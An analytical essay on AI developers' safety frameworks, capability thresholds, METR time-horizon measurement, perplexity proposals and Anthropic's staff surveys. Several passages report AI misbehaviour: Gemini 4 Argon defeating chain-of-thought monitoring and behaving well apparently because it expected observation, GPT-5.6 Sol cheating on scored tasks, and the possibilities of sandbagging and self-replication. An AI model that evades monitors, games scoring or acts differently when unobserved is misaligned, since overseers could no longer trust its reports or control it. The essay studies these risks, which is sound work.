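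Version 3.0 also required a review for "large scale" internal deployments of models that reached an AI research CCL. Version 3.1 instead requires one for "high-risk" deployments, such as automating AI research or building the company's security infrastructure. The change log does not list this change. The new criterion fits the risk better, because a few engineers automating AI research could create more danger than thousands of employees drafting emails. But Google decides which uses are high-risk, and outsiders would find that harder to check than the number of users.

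The wording of the two CCLs is imprecise. "Any team" could mean that the model can replace at least one team, in which case a single small team is enough, or that it can replace whichever team someone picks, in which case Google would be close to automating all of its AI research. "Substantially accelerating" is not quantified, whereas Anthropic specifies a doubling and OpenAI a five-fold speed-up. Google's cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's. If a team costs $10 million a year and a model can do its work for $30 million, the model would not meet Google's condition but would meet Anthropic's, which allows up to five times the team's cost.

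The acceleration level also has a timing problem. A model reaches it only after its use has sped up AI progress, but Google must complete the safety case before using such a model to automate AI research. The first model to reach the level would therefore already have been in high-risk use without the required safety case. Google can avoid this by acting when a model crosses the alert threshold. The framework lets Google apply safeguards before a model reaches a CCL, but does not require a safety case that early.

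For weapons, Google expects that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model, so the tests have to be conservative. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort than Google into AI research, so it may use its own research progress as evidence alongside tests. That expectation seems plausible for a company competing to build the best models. However, the result then depends on how well Google's staff use the model. If they use a very capable model clumsily, or for only a few tasks, progress will not speed up much and the model's ability could go unnoticed.

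### Whether a lower tier gives earlier warning

A common complaint about capability thresholds is that by the time a developer crosses one, it is too late to prepare. The LessWrong critic argued this about OpenAI's five-fold speed-up. Flynn and colleagues say the new TCLs will help Google find less extreme risks sooner. A model that reaches a TCL needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but not a safety case.

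This should work reasonably well for weapons, because the TCL covers the same people as the CCL but less destructive attacks. A model will probably be able to help with those attacks first, so Google would have to assess its safeguards before the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Google still has to decide where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, and it has not published a definition of either.

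The TCL for stealth replaces provisional guidance with a rule that Google has to apply, and a model can reach it without having accelerated AI research at all. But the TCL does not measure research ability, so a model that makes research 40% faster but is poor at evading oversight would not reach it. Google may also not consider 40% substantial enough for the CCL. Research ability, cybersecurity and manipulation have no lower tier, so early warning in those areas still depends on the alert thresholds.

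The stealth TCL also gives propensity more weight than the CCLs do. Google can accept the risk without showing that its safeguards are effective if it judges the model very unlikely to have tendencies that would cause significant harm. This may be proportionate for a lower tier, but it is hard to establish the tendencies of a model that can evade oversight.

### Security and the rest of the industry

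Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for the weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation CCLs from level 2 on RAND's scale to "Security Level 2+". The additions are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. They may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, checks for tampering with training data, and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop.

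frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the change as a commitment to a higher standard. That is slightly too generous, because Google only recommends the level. It may also accept weaker security if this matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google justifies stopping at security level 2+ for weapons partly on the grounds that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. But a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them for others to use, and Google itself says that a leak could be highly damaging. For cybersecurity, Google expects automated defenses and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, so it thinks the benefits of stronger security would probably not outweigh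 the harm to innovation.

Google also argues that its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one set is stolen is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one company makes theft impossible, the figure falls to 19%. If all three reduce their own risk to 1%, it falls to about 3%. Collective action is much better, but one company acting alone still removes nearly a third of the risk in this example. Acting alone would achieve less if thieves switched to the other two companies, and more if the company's model were the most capable of the three.

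The argument is weaker for misalignment, because monitoring protects Google from a misaligned model on its own systems whatever other companies do. Google also notes that strong security can stop a model from copying itself to outside systems, and that benefit doesn't depend on competitors either.

A provision about matching other models could also keep everyone's standards low. If the comparison includes rivals' models, three companies with weak security could each call their own adequate because it matches the others'. Google similarly counts weak safeguards on other public models as a reason to think that releasing its own model adds little risk. OpenAI has a comparable clause for a rival's release, but it must announce when it uses the clause, which Google's framework does not require.

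Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a global body to set common standards. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the reviews could later become mandatory. They would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and attempts by models to bypass safeguards. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objects that Hassabis has no plan for what to do once the body finds that a model is dangerous. An if-then framework is supposed to supply that plan, but Google's leaves many of the details until a model reaches the threshold. Google explains that it cannot always predict which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that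 risk assessment still involves some subjective judgement.

### What Google found in Gemini 4 Argon

Google's reporting has become much more detailed. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no published model card (a summary of a model's abilities, limits and test results), although Google had promised to disclose such information. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from that November, still treated misalignment as exploratory. The safety report on Argon is 217 pages long and includes new studies of loss of control, the model's tendencies, and automation in Google DeepMind's research.

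Google at first withheld Argon from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. According to the executive summary, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cybersecurity and biological weapons information, as well as the TCL for stealth. The stealth finding is doubly cautious because the TCL is itself a level at which Google could not rule out that a model might undermine human control. Google responded with new safeguards, including a system for monitoring agents.

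The AI research CCLs are not on that list. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against those CCLs and separately examines how AI research inside the company has changed. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work with humans still involved.

Those two findings are compatible. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code. If a model cuts the coding to three hours, the project still takes 73 hours. Google would have automated 90% of the coding time but made the whole project only 37% faster. The finding does not show how well the model would do the remaining work if staff relied on it more.

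Thezvi found the report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a score meant, and because Google compared Argon with different older models in ways that always favored Argon. He adds that developers increasingly run many tests and then make a "holistic" judgement. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture but fails completely if it only wants to appear safe, though he considers the three main developers' practical decisions reasonable so far.

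By his account, Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, but the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so somewhat worsens its performance on hard tasks. Level 2, which Google removed six months before publishing these results, was meant to catch this ability to evade monitoring. The results do not show that Argon would have reached Level 2, which concerned the risk to human control. Google still relies heavily on such monitoring and avoids using the monitors' output in training, because that could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

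Evidence about Argon's tendencies is also harder to interpret because, according to thezvi, the model recognizes tests much more often than its predecessors did. In one example he quotes, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler because the hijacking would become a famous case of deceptive AI in a research paper. That was the right decision, but the reason suggests that Argon might behave differently if it did not expect researchers to be watching.

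Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that thousands of Google employees already use Argon for coding, research and writing, and that agents running on it are helping to translate projects of more than 800,000 lines of code into another programming language. Most of this is probably ordinary work, but whether any of it counts as high-risk internal use depends on how much contributes to AI research.

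Google's conclusion about AI research differs from those of its two main competitors. Anthropic decided in November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. All three companies could be right, because OpenAI's High threshold measures how much a model helps each researcher, which need not make overall progress much faster, and Anthropic can decide that it has met its threshold based on a forecast. Until Google says how much acceleration it considers substantial, outsiders can't tell whether its research has changed less than its competitors' or its threshold is higher.

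## What capability tests can show about a threshold

OpenAI decided that Astra had reached a cybersecurity threshold, while Google said only that it could not rule out that Argon was approaching one. Both findings were based on test scores, and a developer has to make several choices to get from a score to a finding.

### From a score to a finding

A threshold usually describes something nobody can test directly, so the developer first needs tasks that can stand in for it. For a cybersecurity threshold, testers might ask the model to find flaws in 20 programs. They try to elicit the model's full ability, then count the successes and check that the model solved the tasks instead of tricking the scoring program. They compare the score with a cut-off, say 10 programs out of 20, which they should have chosen before seeing the results.

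If the evidence is clear, the developer finds that the model has reached the threshold or that it has not. If the evidence is unclear, the developer finds that it cannot rule the capability out. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, that finding was enough to require stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Even a well-run test may be inconclusive. Suppose the model finds flaws in eight of the 20 programs, which is below the cut-off of ten. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on programs of this kind runs from about 19% to 64%, so the developer can't be confident that the model would stay below ten on another 20 programs.

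### Easy tests and demanding tests

A test's difficulty determines which findings it can support. Suppose 100 out of 200 models have a dangerous ability. On an easy test of textbook questions, 99 of the dangerous models pass, but so do 60 of the harmless ones. On a demanding test, where the models have to carry out most of the dangerous task themselves, only 60 of the dangerous models and one of the harmless ones pass.

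| Test | Share of models that are dangerous, among those that pass | Among those that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62% | 2% |
| Demanding | 98% | 29% |

If a model fails the easy test, its developer can be fairly sure that it lacks the dangerous capability, but a pass shows little because so many harmless models also pass. Passing the demanding test is strong evidence that a model has the capability, though there is still a 29% chance that a model that fails has it.

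Many current models pass the easy tests and fail, or never take, the demanding ones. In the example, if the two results are independent among the dangerous models and among the rest, 40% of the models that pass the first test and fail the second are dangerous. Anthropic was in roughly this position when its models passed most of its quick biology tests. OpenAI could say more about Astra because breaking into a hardened browser is a demanding test.

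Hard tests need specialists and a lot of time, so developers have good reason to start with easy ones. But each generation of models passes more of the easy tests, so developers have to find harder ones or rely on other evidence, such as surveys of their own staff.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A test with one cut-off shows only whether a model is above or below it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which instead draws on tasks of widely varying difficulty. The original software and research tasks took a skilled person between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

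Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on every task and times people on the same tasks. METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter because the model succeeds more often on easier tasks.

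The curve amounts to a rule about the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^k

The exponent k describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. The forum user tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* that METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Since 137 minutes is about 5.5 times 25 minutes, 5.5^k must equal 4, which gives k ≈ 0.81. This value and the 50% horizon determine the rest of the curve.

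| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

GPT-5's horizon of about two hours refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work. GPT-5 may finish a two-hour task in minutes, or fail one that would take a person ten minutes. The curve implies that GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, although few people would rely on the curve that far from its middle.

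The relevant point on the curve depends on the harm. A company that wants a model to do research without checking every result needs high reliability. An attacker can use a much less reliable model, because a failed attempt may have little consequence and the attacker can see whether it worked. If GPT-5 had an independent 26% chance of success on each attempt at an eight-hour task, ten attempts would give it a 95% chance of at least one success. In practice, retrying helps less, because 26% is an average over tasks, and the model may never solve some of them.

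### How far one generation can move

The horizons of leading models have grown quickly. The figures below come from METR. The earlier ones are rounded as in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and Opus 4.5's is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
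| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The estimate rose about 2.4-fold in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

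Jumps of this size matter for any developer that relies on an early warning. If a threshold corresponded to a 24-hour horizon and the alert were set at 12 hours, a model with a ten-hour horizon would not trigger it, and a successor with a horizon 2.4 times as long would reach the threshold without warning. The developer would have needed to set the alert below ten hours.

However, how much harder tasks become when their length is multiplied by a given amount depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises about as METR's method assumes. Going from three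 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are ten-fold increases.

On this analysis, much of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 came in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. The 18-fold rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 came entirely above that range, so it probably reflects much more improvement than the multiples alone suggest.

### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

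To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Lee says Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its ability. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the high end is 13 times that estimate.

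Cotra gives two reasons for the uncertainty besides saturation. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR more often had to guess how much time a person would need for the long ones. METR gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview because it considers the suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Choices in the analysis also matter more when hard tasks are scarce. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. GPT-5's 214-minute horizon predates the correction, which could lower it to as little as 171 minutes.

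The choice of tasks made an even larger difference for GPT-5. Its horizon was 137 minutes on the original suite and 214 minutes, or 56% longer, on the revised suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. The new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, so the two results are compatible. But a developer with a three-hour cut-off would have found GPT-5 below it on the original suite and above it on the revised one.

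None of this casts much doubt on the overall growth. Even if GPT-5's true horizon was 214 minutes and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom of its interval, the horizon still grew by about half in six months. But a threshold depends on where a particular model stands, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for rapid improvement.

METR has since added harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and concluded that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

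The models did worse when a task called for judgement. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are useful evidence about the thresholds for automated research. A model that cannot design a useful evaluation probably cannot replace a company's entire research staff, because designing evaluations is part of the job. But it could still help double the pace of progress if people supply the judgement and the model does most of the programming. Anthropic's threshold covers both replacing the staff and doubling the pace of progress.

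### When a model cheats

The result of a capability test can depend heavily on how it is scored. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, reaching a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of treating them gave 71 hours.

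The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about 18 months of progress, longer than the time between GPT-5 and any later model in the table.

It is not obvious whether a developer should count a run in which the model cheated as a failure or a success. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could also have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with research or engineering skill that it did not demonstrate. Some kinds of cheating are relevant to a cybersecurity threshold, because breaking into a scoring program takes a skill that an attacker would want.

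The LessWrong post that criticized OpenAI's self-improvement threshold proposed halting development when a model's horizon passes two months, or roughly 340 hours of work. Sol's lowest value is one thirtieth of that limit. Its highest value is a lower bound, so the horizon it represents might already exceed the limit. A numerical threshold would therefore need a rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats, and the developer or an outside body would have to set that rule before testing. The best practical remedy is to repair the tasks and run them again, because any scoring rule is a guess about what the model would have done if it could not cheat.

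### Benchmarks and real research

Witkin's main objection in *Against the METR graph* is that METR's tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased. METR itself lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores them, so they leave little room for value judgements. They involve no other autonomous agents, they seldom require careful use of limited resources, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences.

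Agents seem to manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which draws on the company's records of its own research, estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% success rate on real research tasks of around three hours, while Mythos Preview reaches that rate on tasks of at least 16 hours in METR's suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at an 80% success rate, where the task lengths derived from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those from work inside OpenAI and Google.

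The gap is real but hard to measure, because OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people and because a colleague's request may depend on background that nobody wrote down for the agent. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so the average depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

For automated research, the gap suggests that a long horizon on a benchmark is weak evidence that a model has reached the threshold. Discounting benchmark results in the same way would be risky for cyberattacks. An attack either gets into the target or doesn't, much as a benchmark program either passes its automatic checks or fails, so benchmark performance may carry over better to attacks than to research.

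### Testing self-replication in parts

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the individual skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model onto it, because releasing a model to see whether it would spread across the internet would be unsafe. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

A model's chance of replicating can be well below or above its 60% success rate on the parts. If replication took four independent steps and the model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If it could try ten times without anyone noticing, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on whether an early failure would alert somebody.

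The component tests also leave out most of the defenses an escaping model would face. The model would have to get past its developer's security, then past cloud companies that check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts, and keep running while people looked for it. Even a high score on these tests does not show whether a model would try to replicate without instructions.

The low scores two years earlier were more informative, because a model that fails almost every component is very unlikely to complete the whole sequence. At 60%, a developer can no longer rule out self-replication from component scores and needs to test the full sequence in a realistic simulation. None of the three frameworks now requires such a test for self-replication alone.

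### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test might follow rules it would break elsewhere, or might sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. Sandbagging mainly undermines findings that a model has not reached a threshold, because a success is still evidence of capability once testers have ruled out cheating.

Developers can look for hidden ability by training a copy of the model on the task, or by checking whether its score is suspiciously low for a model that does well on similar tasks. Neither method is certain to work. Models are also likely to detect tests more often, so it will become harder to show with tests alone that a new model is safely below a threshold, which is the finding developers most want.

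### Perplexity as a common measure

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of measurement. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text and agree on limits based partly on that measure.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is, on average, by the tokens that actually follow. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to those tokens, then for N tokens:

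perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens that came next in a text probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Its perplexity is (4 × 2 × 8)^(1/3), the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

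OpenAI publishes the logarithm of its models' perplexity on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. Lower scores are better, and zero would be perfect prediction. The scores are for base models, which have had pretraining (the initial training to predict text) but not the later training that turns them into assistants. The right-hand perplexity figures below assume natural logarithms, as is usual.

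| Model | What Pachocki associates with it | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A more recent model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Future models | Unknown new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Perplexity is a useful measure because it does not run out of hard tasks as a benchmark does. A developer can compare GPT-3.5 with a model four years newer on the same text. Perplexity reflects both more computing power and better algorithms, whether people or AI systems invented them. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for research on monitoring to keep up.

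He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' chains of thought. This has the usual if-then form, but its condition is a general measure of prediction rather than a particular dangerous ability.

### The limits Pachocki concedes

Pachocki acknowledges four problems with perplexity. The most serious for a threshold is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

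*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) observes from the published graph that pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon rose about 90-fold, from about four minutes to about six hours. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed almost all of that improvement. It would also give developers a reason to put more effort into later training, where progress would not count toward the limit.

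The second problem is that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, which use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. In the three-token example, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64, so its perplexity was the cube root of 64, which is 4. If another company's model gave the passage the same probability but divided it into six tokens, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2, even though its prediction was no better.

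One solution is to measure surprise per byte of text instead of per token. A probability of 1/64 is six bits of surprise, so if the passage is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.5 bits per byte. thezvi reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested this approach when he announced a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Other companies would need a common test set that none of them had trained on.

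Third, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. A developer whose model scores 0.69 still doesn't know whether to protect against biological weapons, cyberattacks or something else.

The last problem is that nobody knows the lowest achievable log-perplexity. It can't be zero, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. An improvement from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.4. Equal improvements in the score could therefore reflect very different gains in ability, and Pachocki expects small improvements to matter more as models approach the floor.

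Because of these weaknesses, perplexity can't replace capability thresholds, but it could be a good signal for when to test again. Anthropic and OpenAI originally used growth in effective compute for that purpose, and perplexity measures the result of pretraining more directly. A developer could run a full set of tests whenever perplexity fell by an agreed amount and after any major improvement in later training.

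On November 30, OpenAI said that perplexity, used with other evaluations, is the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. It wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit.

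## What staff judgement and measures of progress can show

Capability tests are least helpful for automated AI research. The thresholds for it describe a whole job or the pace of a whole field, while a test consists of separate tasks that a program can score. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

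### Why the tests stopped helping

Anthropic used to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for entry-level research by showing that the model failed tests of skills a junior researcher needs. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the cut-offs on most of these tests, and Opus 4.6 generally did better. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
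| Speeding up a kernel (a small program for a core calculation) | 100-fold | 252-fold | 427-fold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 17-fold | 34-fold |
| Short research tasks, combined score | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Hard software bugs fixed, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21 | 21.2 |
| Writing a compiler, share of complex checks passed | 90% | 69% | 66% |

The models had not passed every test, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the compiler test. A failure shows that a model is below the threshold only if the job requires the skill being tested, and passing was never strong evidence that a model could do the job. Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.5 system card that the tests resemble short pieces of a junior researcher's day, whereas the job takes weeks of planning, investigation and working with colleagues. Anthropic considered building longer tests,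 but thought it might be cheaper and more accurate to measure how much the models helped its own staff.

Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 sped up the kernel 190-fold, which Anthropic equates with nearly eight hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, the same model reached 427-fold, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. A developer that tests only with its standard scaffold assumes that nobody will soon build a better one.

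### Asking the staff

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical employees, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research, estimated how much it raised their productivity, and said whether it could completely automate a junior researcher's job. Anthropic would rule out the threshold if fewer than half said yes and the median productivity estimate was below threefold.

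This cut-off was lenient, because Anthropic would still have concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold even if eight of the 18 had said it could do a junior researcher's whole job. Two people called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats, but nobody thought it had crossed the threshold.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people from a wider range of roles and set no cut-off in advance. It asked whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

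Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's capabilities on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

The employees' comments may be more useful than the count. They wrote that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, had trouble changing its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Some had seen it finish a week's work in less than a day with a little help. A developer can check whether the next model still has those weaknesses, which is easier than interpreting a change from zero votes to one.

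The productivity estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The average gain was 220% for Opus 4.5 but only 152% for Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 is generally the better model, probably because Anthropic asked fewer heavy users the second time. A few people can also change the average substantially. If only one person gave the highest estimate for Opus 4.6, which was 700%, the average for the other 15 was about 115%. The median gain was 100% in both surveys, meaning that the typical respondent thought the model doubled their productivity.

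### What METR made of the survey

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion but finds the Risk Report's evidence for it inadequate.

One serious problem was that the answer options were too coarse. The most sceptical option was that replacement within three months was unlikely, which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would have given the same answer as if they had put it at zero, even though 40% is far above the very low risk that Anthropic was trying to establish.

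Another weakness is that Anthropic held follow-up conversations with the five people whose answers implied more risk, but not with the 11 whose answers implied less. If any of those 11 had imagined a much harder job than the one in the question, nobody would have found out, so corrections could only lower the number who thought the model was close. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so "none of the 16" was inaccurate, and it expected Anthropic to correct this.

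The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Anthropic told them that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor. It was more concerned that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work, which it had learned from running controlled trials with software developers.

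METR's most important objection is that Anthropic asked staff whether a model could fully replace a researcher, but research could speed up enormously without that happening. For example, AI systems could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people only chose the direction. Even in a perfect survey, a confident "no" would not rule out such a speed-up.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated an important field of research. That public record is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model. A model that a company uses only internally has no such record.

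thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was blunter about the whole process: "We're relying on vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions." He supported the release, and thought other developers' systems were worse, but in the second part of his review thezvi predicted that Anthropic's process would not reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

Some of the problems are easy to fix. METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an answer option for chances below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage. Anthropic could also score its employees' forecasts, since a forecast about the next three months can be checked once they have passed. After a few rounds, it would know whose judgement deserves more weight.

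### Acting as if the model had crossed

Anthropic supplemented the survey with a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, which it published in February as it had promised. Such reports assess the risk that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own through sabotage, and the safeguards against this. When it published the report, Anthropic also admitted that its assessments had become more subjective than it liked.

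The entry-level threshold required an argument of this kind and ASL-3 security. Opus 4.6 already had the security, and Anthropic's report supplied the argument, so both safeguards were in place even if the survey result was mistaken.

This is a sensible way to handle an unreliable measurement, and it resembles Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed it. But it works only when the safeguards are easy enough to adopt on suspicion. The next research threshold in the old policy called for at least ASL-4 security, which would have to protect the weights from theft by states. No company could add that level of security within weeks in response to worrying answers from five people in a survey. Developers need more accurate evidence that a safeguard is necessary when it is harder to adopt.

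### From replacing a junior to doubling the pace

Later that month Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold and began asking whether its models could replace its entire research staff or help double the pace of AI progress. The new threshold had its first major test in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview exceeded the cut-offs on all of Anthropic's automated research tests, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an independent summary of its system card. One of 18 surveyed employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Its main reason was daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic also published examples of the model's shortcomings compared with its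 researchers, and of attempts to fix them.

Anthropic judged the pace of progress using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic compared how steeply the scores rose before and after a chosen date. *Section 2*, a more detailed summary of the same system card, reports that scores rose between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast after that date as before it, depending on the date chosen.

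A range this wide is unsurprising when the later slope is estimated from only a few models. If two models come out three months apart and the true pace is 15 points a year, their scores should differ by just under four points. If the newer model's score is two points too high, the estimated pace rises to 23 points a year. Such errors are likely because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview. In a passage quoted by the forum user andsoitis, Anthropic acknowledged that the size of the upward bend varied significantly when the company changed the data or the method.

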